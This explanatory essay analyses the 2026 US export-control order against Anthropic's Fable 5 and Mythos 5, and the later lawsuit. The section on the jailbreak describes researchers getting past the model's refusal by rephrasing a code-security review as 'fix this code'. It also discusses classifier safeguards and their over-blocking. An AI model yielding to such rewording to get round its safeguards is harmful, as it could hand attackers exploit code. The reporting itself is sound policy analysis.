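Export law treats some transfers inside the United States as exports, called deemed exports. For example, if a company in Seattle shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, the law counts this as an export to Canada. The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylum holder. Lutnick's letter covered foreign persons everywhere and all foreign destinations, so it also applied to an American logging in from Paris. Anthropic could have continued to serve only people in the United States who were not foreign persons.

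Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the restriction on foreign nationals took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet address shows roughly where users are, but not their citizenship. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work. Facing criminal penalties for any mistake, the company switched both models off for everyone.

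Lutnick knew the order would take the models offline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei read the letter, realised the models would have to come down, and phoned Lutnick, who answered that this was the goal. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Zvi, gives his answer as "That's the point." Officials thus used an export law to take a product away from Americans for 19 days. Their legal position would be weaker if they had to defend that purpose in court, since Dames & Moore offers little support for it.

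A similar letter may not take a model offline for everyone next time. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. A company that already holds such data could comply by cutting off only foreign users.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The two sides disagree about both the technical finding and how Anthropic behaved when it heard of it:

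| | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass opened up | The restricted hacking abilities of Mythos | A few minor flaws, already publicly known |
| Comparison with other models | No other model reached the level of Mythos, so none posed the same risk | Weaker public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws |
| How officials raised the problem | They spent hours asking the company to work with them | They set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details |
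| How Anthropic responded | Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the model | The company asked for details and never refused a fix |

The best-known statement of the government's case came from David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the administration's lead AI official. On June 13 he wrote on X that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that they had imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he declined. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks thought that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious. His account was second-hand, based on conversations with people inside and outside government.

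Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, has given the most detailed public description of the finding. Anthropic had shown her Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers took open-source code with known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. The model refused, but when they then asked it to "fix this code", it did. In several steps, partly by hand, they turned the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work.

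When Anthropic later repeated the exercise with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest models.

An official could reply that the content of this demonstration hardly matters, because a trick that gets around the safeguards to obtain something harmless might also unlock something dangerous. Zvi, who sided with Anthropic on the technical question, compared this argument to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers. He also proposed testing whether the "fix this code" method gets Fable 5 any further than weaker models on real software with a flaw that Mythos can exploit and the weaker models can't. Nobody seems to have published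 such a result.

Anthropic's safeguards use classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and decide whether to block a request. Anthropic had set them to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It replied that Amazon's method got through only requests in this margin, not the dangerous ones. The published evidence mostly supports Anthropic on this point. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but gave no results.

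The evidence on Anthropic's conduct is more mixed. Officials had asked for a fix or a withdrawal. Anthropic can truthfully say it didn't refuse a fix, but it did decline to withdraw the model by the deadline. Even Zvi thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued its case.

### The partial exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic's senior technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether he had told Anthropic the facts behind his concern and given it a chance to fix the problem before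 he acted.

The talks came to resemble the approval process that Executive Order 14409 had said it was not creating. The US official who spoke to Axios said Anthropic's engineers arrived hoping to show they had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate, so the engineers made more. Agency heads then gradually gave their approval.

On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that the company no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the approved organisations were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all in the United States. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change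 the list "at any time".

Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 through Anthropic's own services, and later through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### What Anthropic agreed to

According to the law firm Spencer Fane's summary, Lutnick's June 30 letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with officials on protocols and standards for releasing its present and future models, and to report malicious activity. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

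Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. But the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* records complaints within days of the relaunch about restricted coding tasks and censored answers to basic biology questions.

Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5*. It will give the government early access to a new model and its safeguards when the model significantly advances the frontier in an area that matters to national security. It will also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic had already been doing some of this work for nearly two years.

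None of the published commitments requires Anthropic to wait for permission before a launch. But the promise to work on "protocols and standards" for releases is vague, and officials are well placed to insist on their own interpretation because they can restore the licence requirement. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, but it was still consulting the government about which of them should receive it. In a September interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said the administration now trusted the company: "They've done what we asked."

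### Kessler's testimony on how officials made the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. His prepared statement (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*) was mostly a budget request and did not mention Anthropic. Members asked him about the order, and S&P Global (2026) reported his answers.

Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said it did not need to, because the departments that review licence applications do not have to formally agree to an is-informed letter. Other parts of the government were clearly involved, since Bessent spoke to Amodei by phone that day and Trump had told Lutnick to call. But no set procedure required these officials to record a view or gave any of them a veto.

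Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about the report that Jassy had prompted the order, which he would not confirm or deny. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, and named CAISI.

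That answer is hard to reconcile with the timing. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left CAISI little time to study Amazon's report. If Kessler meant the tests before launch, those had led to no known objection to releasing the model. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Transformer's finding that CAISI was peripheral to the decision is also evidence against Kessler's answer. CAISI may have given Lutnick a hurried warning on June 12 that has not been made public, but Kessler did not describe one.

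The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler presented the restrictions as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. He expected more rules on model releases to follow and pointed companies to Executive Order 14409 in the meantime.

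## Whether export control law covers access to an AI model

When Lutnick required a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he treated a foreign person's use of a model as an export of that model. He named his legal grounds without explaining them, so lawyers have had to reconstruct much of the government's argument. It has three premises:

1. A statute or regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence for these models. Lutnick cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) on emerging technology and a provision of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) on military intelligence. Either would be enough.
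2. A model is the kind of thing that export law controls.
3. Giving a foreign person access to a model exports it.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless set out the case for the government. Export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. If officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking abilities, they could reasonably stop the exports first and argue about the technical details later. This argument explains why officials would want that power, but whether they have it depends on the wording of ECRA and the EAR.

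### Interim controls on emerging technology

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, the Commerce Secretary must establish controls on exports of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The Secretary may use "interim controls", such as "informing a person that a license is required for export", so an is-informed letter is a proper tool under this section. The difficulty for the government is that the technology must be "identified" under subsection (a).

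Under subsection (a), the President leads a standing process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to identify technologies. They must consider how a technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The process must also "include a notice and comment period". A month after ECRA became law, Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) described this as an "interagency, regular order process" that the law effectively requires.

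The most natural reading is that the Secretary can impose an interim control before writing a regulation, but only after the government has identified the technology. The government could reply that this defeats the purpose of an interim control, since a letter that has to wait for public comments is hardly faster than a rule. It could also argue that the comment period may apply to the process as a whole rather than to each technology. In November 2018 the Commerce Department invited comments on 14 broad categories of possible emerging technology, including artificial intelligence. But that notice asked how to identify the technologies that matter within each category and did not identify any itself.

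The four House members who wrote to Lutnick asked whether he had followed the process. They cited the wrong paragraph, but the requirements they had in mind are in subsection (a). No public record seems to show that the government had identified frontier models as an emerging technology before June 12. Kessler's testimony that the letter had no interagency review makes an earlier review of the technology less likely but does not rule one out.

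Under section 4817, the Secretary must also consider which countries already face export restrictions, and the technology's likely users and uses, when deciding how strict a control should be. Lutnick's requirement treated Canada and North Korea alike. Unless evidence of an identification emerges, section 4817 looks like the weaker of his two grounds.

### The rule on military intelligence

Lutnick's other ground does not depend on an identification. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR. The reason must be an "unacceptable risk" that the item will serve military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or an embargoed country such as Iran.

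The regulation defines a military-intelligence end use narrowly, as work on weapons and other military equipment that supports an intelligence branch of the armed forces. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, objected that Lutnick had not explained which of these uses the models made possible. This objection has limited force because the regulation also covers items that may reach a military-intelligence organisation, such as Russia's GRU, regardless of how it would use them. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

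The letter's coverage of every destination and every foreign person is harder to justify. The government's best argument is diversion, the risk that an item sent to an innocent customer ends up with a dangerous one. An officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, might hide his identity and location by using a front company in Cyprus or a stolen Canadian login, and the regulation covers the listed countries' military intelligence services "wherever located". Commerce seems to have reasoned this way, since Lutnick's June 26 letter, quoted by Axios, referred to the department's evaluation of "diversion risks".

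But other parts of the regulation are written as if BIS has a particular customer or use in mind. A company applying for a licence has to describe everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS presumes that it will refuse the application. If Anthropic had applied on behalf of a law office in Toronto, it would have had no such use or user to describe, and BIS would still have presumed refusal. The policy section of ECRA also says that the United States should use export controls "only to the extent necessary" for national security or foreign policy.

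Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written before the letter became public, called is-informed letters routine but, like Mayer Brown, found no precedent for one this broad. A court might accept the diversion theory for anonymous accounts but reject it for Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knows.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has another power that is better suited to concerns about foreign spies, though Lutnick does not appear to have used it. Under its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), American people and companies need a licence for certain activities that support the same military intelligence services. The government would not have to prove that anything was exported, so a company that knowingly ran a hacking model for the GRU could need a licence even if the model never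 left a server in the United States. This power covers only help to those services, so it could not justify cutting off customers in Canada.

### What exactly the government is controlling

The Export Control Reform Act, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, defines an item as "a commodity, software, or technology". Model weights seem to qualify. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called them the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not have to put weights on a control list before the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to them. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, nearly every item in the United States is subject to the EAR unless a specific exclusion applies, although most items need no licence for most destinations.

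In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that created an export control category for the unpublished weights of some advanced models. The forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox* identifies the category as 4E091. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers only to a policy of not enforcing it.

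Lutnick went further than the Biden rule by naming the models themselves. According to Mayer Brown, this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model, and not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under ECRA, technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item", and Lutnick did not say which items Fable 5 was necessary for. The word "models" appears in the EAR's definition of technology, but it has been there since at least 1996.

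The government also has to classify a model as either technology or software. The emerging technology provision covers only technology. But if a model is technology, the government has to show that users receive the information it contains, even though they never see the weights. Calling it software makes it easier to argue that using the model is what counts, but the deemed export rule has an exception for software.

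### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* regulation defines an export in two ways that could apply to a hosted model. The first is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" of an item, which could cover customers abroad. The second is the release or transfer of technology or source code "(but not object code)" to a foreign person inside the country. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and object code is the version that a computer runs.

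Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to repair some code. The request goes to a server in Virginia, where the model computes a reply. The text of that reply leaves the United States for Toronto, while the model's weights stay in Virginia.

A programmer on a work visa in Boston gets the same text without anything leaving the country, so the government would have to show that Anthropic released the model to her. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined "release" in a 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. A company generally releases technology by letting a foreign person inspect something in a way that reveals the technology, or by passing it on in speech or writing. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS clarified at the time that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential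 access". By that reasoning, the programmer has not received the model, because she sees neither its weights nor its source code.

According to both the Harvard Law Review essay and Rozenshtein, however, export controls could cover foreign employees who can open the files containing the weights. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could lock out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem that worries the government.

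In three advisory opinions that Mayer Brown cites, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also took the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions remain on the BIS website, and companies across the industry have relied on them. If BIS abandoned them for AI models, the same reasoning could apply to other online products with military uses, such as tools that scan software for security flaws.

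BIS could try to change the rule. ECRA defines "export" only by what it "includes", which may leave room for more, and BIS describes its regulations as showing how far it has used its authority, not the limits of that authority. But an agency normally has to follow its own regulations until it amends them, and a letter to one company does not amend them.

The government can make at least four arguments that access should count anyway.

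**Software keys.** The closest thing in the EAR to a rule on access is a December 2024 provision under which a software key needs an export licence if the program it unlocks needs one. A login for Fable 5 also lets someone use a program, so the government could argue that Anthropic exports the model whenever it gives a login to a customer abroad. However, the rule seems meant for programs that customers run themselves, since it refers to the "initial export" of a program together with its key. It would also do little to restrict access by foreign persons inside the United States. Giving them object code is not an export, so giving them a key to it should not be one either.

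**Distillation.** In distillation, a company sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The government could argue that access therefore amounts to a slow transfer of the model. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The distillation argument also fits a customer who sends millions of systematic queries much better than one who asks for help with a spreadsheet, so it could support limits on heavy use but does not explain a ban on all foreign users.

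Rozenshtein raised the theory that a model's answer may itself contain technology covered by the EAR, which define the term to include "information necessary" to develop or use a controlled item. Since 2022 BIS has controlled some of the know-how for developing software that breaks into computers, so detailed instructions for building such a program might need a licence. This theory avoids the problem of release because the model plainly reveals its answer to the user.

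This seems to be the government's most promising argument, but it covers only some answers. A soup recipe is not controlled technology, and the 2022 controls exclude reports of software flaws to the people who repair them. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular outputs, and that answers a model has not yet written are only potentially accessible. Rozenshtein himself concluded that the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. That defense would depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

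A court could read "transmission" broadly because a hacking service can be as useful to an adversary as a copy of the software. Congress wrote ECRA partly to keep military advantages from other countries, and a narrow reading would leave a large gap, although filling a gap of that size is usually a job for Congress. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, whom the Cato Institute quotes, saw the gap as a reason to doubt the broad reading. They described the existing rules as "designed for discrete transfers of static information between known parties" and poorly suited to systems that write new answers for anonymous users.

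### Published software and informational materials

Even if a model is an item and access is an export, Anthropic would have further defences. Section 734.7 excludes unclassified technology and software from the EAR once someone has made them available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on an open website qualifies, and so does selling subscriptions that any individual can buy.

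The Harvard Law Review essay considered the exclusion for published technology a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid export controls. The exclusion is hard to apply to the weights of Fable 5, which Anthropic never released to the public, and Anthropic's terms restrict who may use the model and for what. The argument is even weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. But if the government argues that Fable 5's answers disclose its technology to ordinary subscribers, it strengthens the argument that Anthropic published that technology by offering the model to almost anyone who wanted to subscribe.

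The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind US sanctions, contains another limit. It largely bars the President from restricting the export of "informational materials", such as books, films and news reports. The Harvard Law Review essay says the EAR lack this limit. That appears to be a mistake, because the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4813* applies the limit to the government's authority under ECRA, and section 4817 repeats it for emerging technology.

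A customer suing over the order has argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. A short story or a summary of a court case fits that description fairly well, but it is less clear that working attack code does. The government could also point to the Treasury Department's sanctions rules, which protect only materials that already exist when the parties make their deal, because Fable 5 writes its answers afterwards. But that restriction is in Treasury's regulations, not the statute, so a court need not apply it to export controls.

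### What Congress and BIS have done about remote access

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote about it in June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein took the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it.

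The inference is reasonable, but courts should not give it much weight. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have, and one chamber's views in 2026 are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The bill is better evidence of how people who work on export controls understood the law before June. If it became law, it would remove much of the doubt about the third premise, but it would still cover only access by foreigners.

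The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued its own rule to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. For example, a Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips might rent time on the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a BIS press release from November 15, says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

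Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips destined for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on November 19.

BIS therefore regulated remote use by controlling the chips. The export is the shipment of the chip to the data centre, and whether the exporter needs a licence depends on which customers the data centre serves. BIS did not have to treat a Shanghai customer's remote login as an export. This is consistent with the older view that remote use is not itself an export, but BIS may have chosen this method because it was safer, not because it accepts that view. Either way, BIS can restrict remote use through a published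 rule that applies to every company, at least when providing that use involves sending an item across a border.

### One model, three launches

Suppose a company in Ohio trains a model with hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos 5. CAISI tests it under a voluntary agreement, and the company prepares to launch. BIS then sends a letter requiring a licence for any export of the model to a foreign person anywhere. What the letter can stop depends on how the company releases the model:

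| Launch | If remote use is not an export | If remote use is an export |
|---|---|---|
| To verified Americans in the US, through the company's servers | Access to the weights by the company's foreign employees | Any use of the model by those employees |
| To the whole world, through the company's servers | Access to the weights by foreign employees, and copies sent to servers abroad | All of that, plus use by customers abroad and by foreign persons in the US |
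| As downloadable weights | Downloads by foreign persons, unless the weights count as published | The same downloads, plus use by foreign persons of copies that the company hosts |

In the first launch, the company checks identity documents and serves only people in the United States who do not count as foreign persons. Under section 734.18, sending technology or software to them from within the country is not an export. No licence requirement would apply, even if a court accepted every disputed part of the government's argument, so BIS could not use the letter to stop the launch itself. The company would still need to keep some of its foreign staff away from the model and watch for customers who lend their accounts to people abroad. An American who logged in from Paris could raise the same question as any other user in France.

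The second launch resembles that of Fable 5. If remote use is not an export, the company can keep serving customers in Toronto from Ohio. It would still need a licence to copy the weights to a data centre in Ireland, for example to give European customers faster answers. BIS could attach conditions to that licence about whom the data centre serves, much as it did for chips in November. If remote use is an export, the company needs licences for all its foreign customers but can still legally serve Americans at home. Anthropic lost its American users in June because it could not separate them from its foreign users.

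The risk of losing foreign customers could persuade a company to wait even when the government has no power to make it. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next AI company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in Executive Order 14409. That threat is serious for a company with a large business abroad, but much weaker for one that sells mainly to American banks and hospitals.

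The third launch seems at first to be the easiest for BIS to stop. Anyone abroad who downloads the weights receives the complete model, so BIS would not have to argue about whether a prompt exports anything. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so BIS would have to act before then.

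But section 734.7 treats unclassified software on an open website as published and therefore outside the EAR. BIS could argue that the weights are subject to its rules until the company posts them, so a letter that arrives before then can prevent the posting. The company would answer that the regulation lists posting on the internet as one way software leaves the EAR. The company seems to have the better reading. The Biden rule on weights also did not control published weights.

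BIS could change this by regulation. It already makes an exception for computer files that let a machine produce a gun or gun frame. Those files remain subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for the weights of dangerous models, if it survived a free speech challenge, would be the closest thing in export law to a ban on a domestic release. Foreigners can use an open download page as easily as Americans can, so the company would have to take the page down. It could still send the weights to people it had verified were Americans, because those transfers would not be exports.

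## The Legion LegalTech lawsuit and whether a court can review such an order

Legion LegalTech Corp., an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington to strike down the June 12 order (Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Anthropic itself never asked a court to do so. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion then dropped the suit, apparently before any judge had ruled on the order. Anyone who sues over a similar order will first have to address ECRA, in which Congress ruled out most of the usual ways to challenge an order in court.

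### What Legion claimed

Legion's software drafts legal documents and manages cases. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company depended on Anthropic's models and that its development team included Canadians working from Canada. These developers would have lost Fable 5 even if Anthropic could have checked users' nationality and kept serving Americans.

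The complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". This wording follows the test for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have suspended the controls during the case. A judge grants one only if the plaintiff will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. Lost income usually does not qualify, but courts in Washington make an exception when the losses threaten the business's survival.

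MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding three statutes:

- **The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).** Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026) reported.
- **The International Emergency Economic Powers Act.** Legion relied here on the protection for informational materials.
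- **The Administrative Procedure Act (APA).** Legion's factual objections fit best here. It said that every frontier model can review code and find flaws, so the jailbreak was no reason to single out Anthropic.

Legion asked the court to vacate the order, and press reports mention no claim for money. The government usually has 60 days to answer a complaint, and it withdrew the controls after seven days. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion, confirms that the dismissal followed the return of the models. The firm did not give the date or terms of the dismissal. A plaintiff who drops a case before the government answers does not need the judge's permission and can normally file again.

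Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Those are ordinary complaints under the APA, but ECRA makes them very hard to bring.

### What the exemption removes

Under section 4821 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, functions exercised under ECRA "shall not be subject to" a list of APA provisions. The list takes away most of what a company would normally argue:

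- Sections 553 to 559 contain the procedures an agency must follow. Without them, a company cannot use the APA to object that BIS skipped public comments, held no hearing, or revoked a licence without first giving it a chance to put things right.
- Sections 701 to 706 govern review in court. Without them, a company cannot use the APA to argue that BIS ignored evidence, gave poor reasons, treated competitors differently or misread the statute.

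Legion is arguing that the order is unreasonable when it points to other frontier models, so the exemption probably rules that argument out. Legion could have replied that an order outside ECRA's authority is not a function exercised "under" ECRA, but a judge would be unlikely to accept that reading because it would let anyone avoid the exemption just by alleging a legal error.

Congress wrote a similar exemption into the Export Administration Act of 1979, one of ECRA's predecessors. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, described licensing decisions under that act as "final and unreviewable".

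The Export Administration Act of 1979 restricted court review but did not eliminate it. In United States v. Bozarov (1992), a man accused of exporting equipment to Bulgaria without a licence argued that the act was unconstitutional because it left officials unchecked by the courts. A federal appeals court in California upheld the act, partly because judges could still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their delegated power.

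### How narrow an ultra vires claim is

An ultra vires claim (ultra vires is Latin for "beyond the powers") is a claim that an official acted wholly outside the power a statute grants. Such claims are older than the APA and do not depend on it, so the exemption does not bar them.

The Supreme Court defined the ultra vires claim narrowly in Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025). Texas and a local landowner opposed a federal licence for storing spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. Only parties to the licensing proceeding could use the ordinary route to court, and the Court held that neither challenger was a party. By six votes to three, it also rejected their argument that the commission had acted ultra vires. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a challenger must show more than a misreading of the statute. The agency must have acted "contrary to a specific prohibition" in it, and the challenger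 must have no other adequate way to get the decision reviewed. He compared the claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

Two earlier cases show how this works under ECRA. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the court where Legion sued, decided both in July 2022. In the first, FedEx objected that the Commerce Department could penalise it for helping with an illegal export even if it did not know what was in the package. FedEx argued that aiding a violation has always required knowledge. The court, in an opinion by Judge Millett (2022), ruled against FedEx because nothing in ECRA clearly forbade the department's stricter reading.

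The other case concerned Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang. The department had restricted exports to it over forced labour in the region. Changji Esquel argued that ECRA did not allow restrictions based on human rights. In his opinion, Judge Katsas (2022) considered whether the department had crossed "clear and mandatory" limits. The court found that it probably had not and refused an injunction.

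This test changes which objections to Lutnick's letter are worth making. The argument that using a hosted model is not an export may be the best one on the merits, but it is a weak basis for an ultra vires claim because ECRA does not say that remote access falls outside the term "export." A judge could think the department's reading is wrong and still let the order stand.

A challenger has a stronger argument under the emerging technology provision, because it ties interim controls to technology the government has already identified. But the provision does not expressly forbid controls on other technology, and a challenger who won on this point would still have to defeat Lutnick's other ground, the military intelligence rule.

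Legion's argument about informational materials is the right kind of argument, because Congress wrote that protection as a limit on the government's power, and it applies whichever ground Lutnick used. But Congress was thinking of books and films. A court would have to find that the limit *clearly* covers a model that writes new text and working code on request.

### What Loper Bright changes

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended it in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still learn from an agency's experience, and they must respect any discretion that Congress has delegated to the agency.

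Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, argued that the decision exposes agencies to more litigation, especially those that rely on broad terms. BIS, for example, uses "national security" to justify adding companies to its Entity List of foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply.

The risk to BIS seems smaller for an order like Lutnick's. The Court based Loper Bright on section 706 of the APA, which requires judges to decide all relevant questions of law, and ECRA's exemption covers that section. An ultra vires claim also requires a clear violation, so a company would not win just because a judge preferred its reading. Loper Bright would matter more if the government prosecuted a company for defying an order, because the court would then have to decide whether the company had broken the law.

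BIS may also ask the court to defer to its reading of its own regulations, including the definition of an export. Under Kisor v. Wilkie (2019), courts defer only if a regulation is genuinely ambiguous, and rarely if the new reading takes people by surprise. BIS would have to explain three opinions in which it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export.

A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The government would then have to show that Congress clearly permitted the order, whereas the ultra vires test requires the company to show that the order violated a clear prohibition. An article in War on the Rocks warned that if courts extend the doctrine to AI, only explicit legislation will give the government a durable power to act on the results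 of model testing. But Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a separate opinion in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy, so the government would have a good chance of persuading a court not to apply it.

### How judges treat claims about danger

In national security cases, courts defer more to the government on facts than on law. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court accepted the government's view that even peaceful legal training could help terrorist groups. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials often have to act on informed judgment before they have firm evidence. Lutnick could make the same argument about a jailbreak that might expose more dangerous abilities.

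Judges review the evidence when a statute allows it. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's supply chain designation, the government had to give the court an administrative record, the material behind its decision. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge introduced that record by writing, "The record is slim." But a slim record does not always decide the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain.

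A customer or developer challenging an export order might never see such a file, because the duty to produce one comes mainly from the APA. If the suit raised only ultra vires claims, the judge could rule without deciding how dangerous the jailbreak was.

### Constitutional claims and the right to see the evidence

An agency that Congress exempts from the APA is still bound by the Constitution. In Webster v. Doe (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he disclosed that he was gay. The Supreme Court held that he could not challenge the dismissal under the APA but could bring constitutional claims, and that Congress would have to be very clear if it meant to bar such claims.

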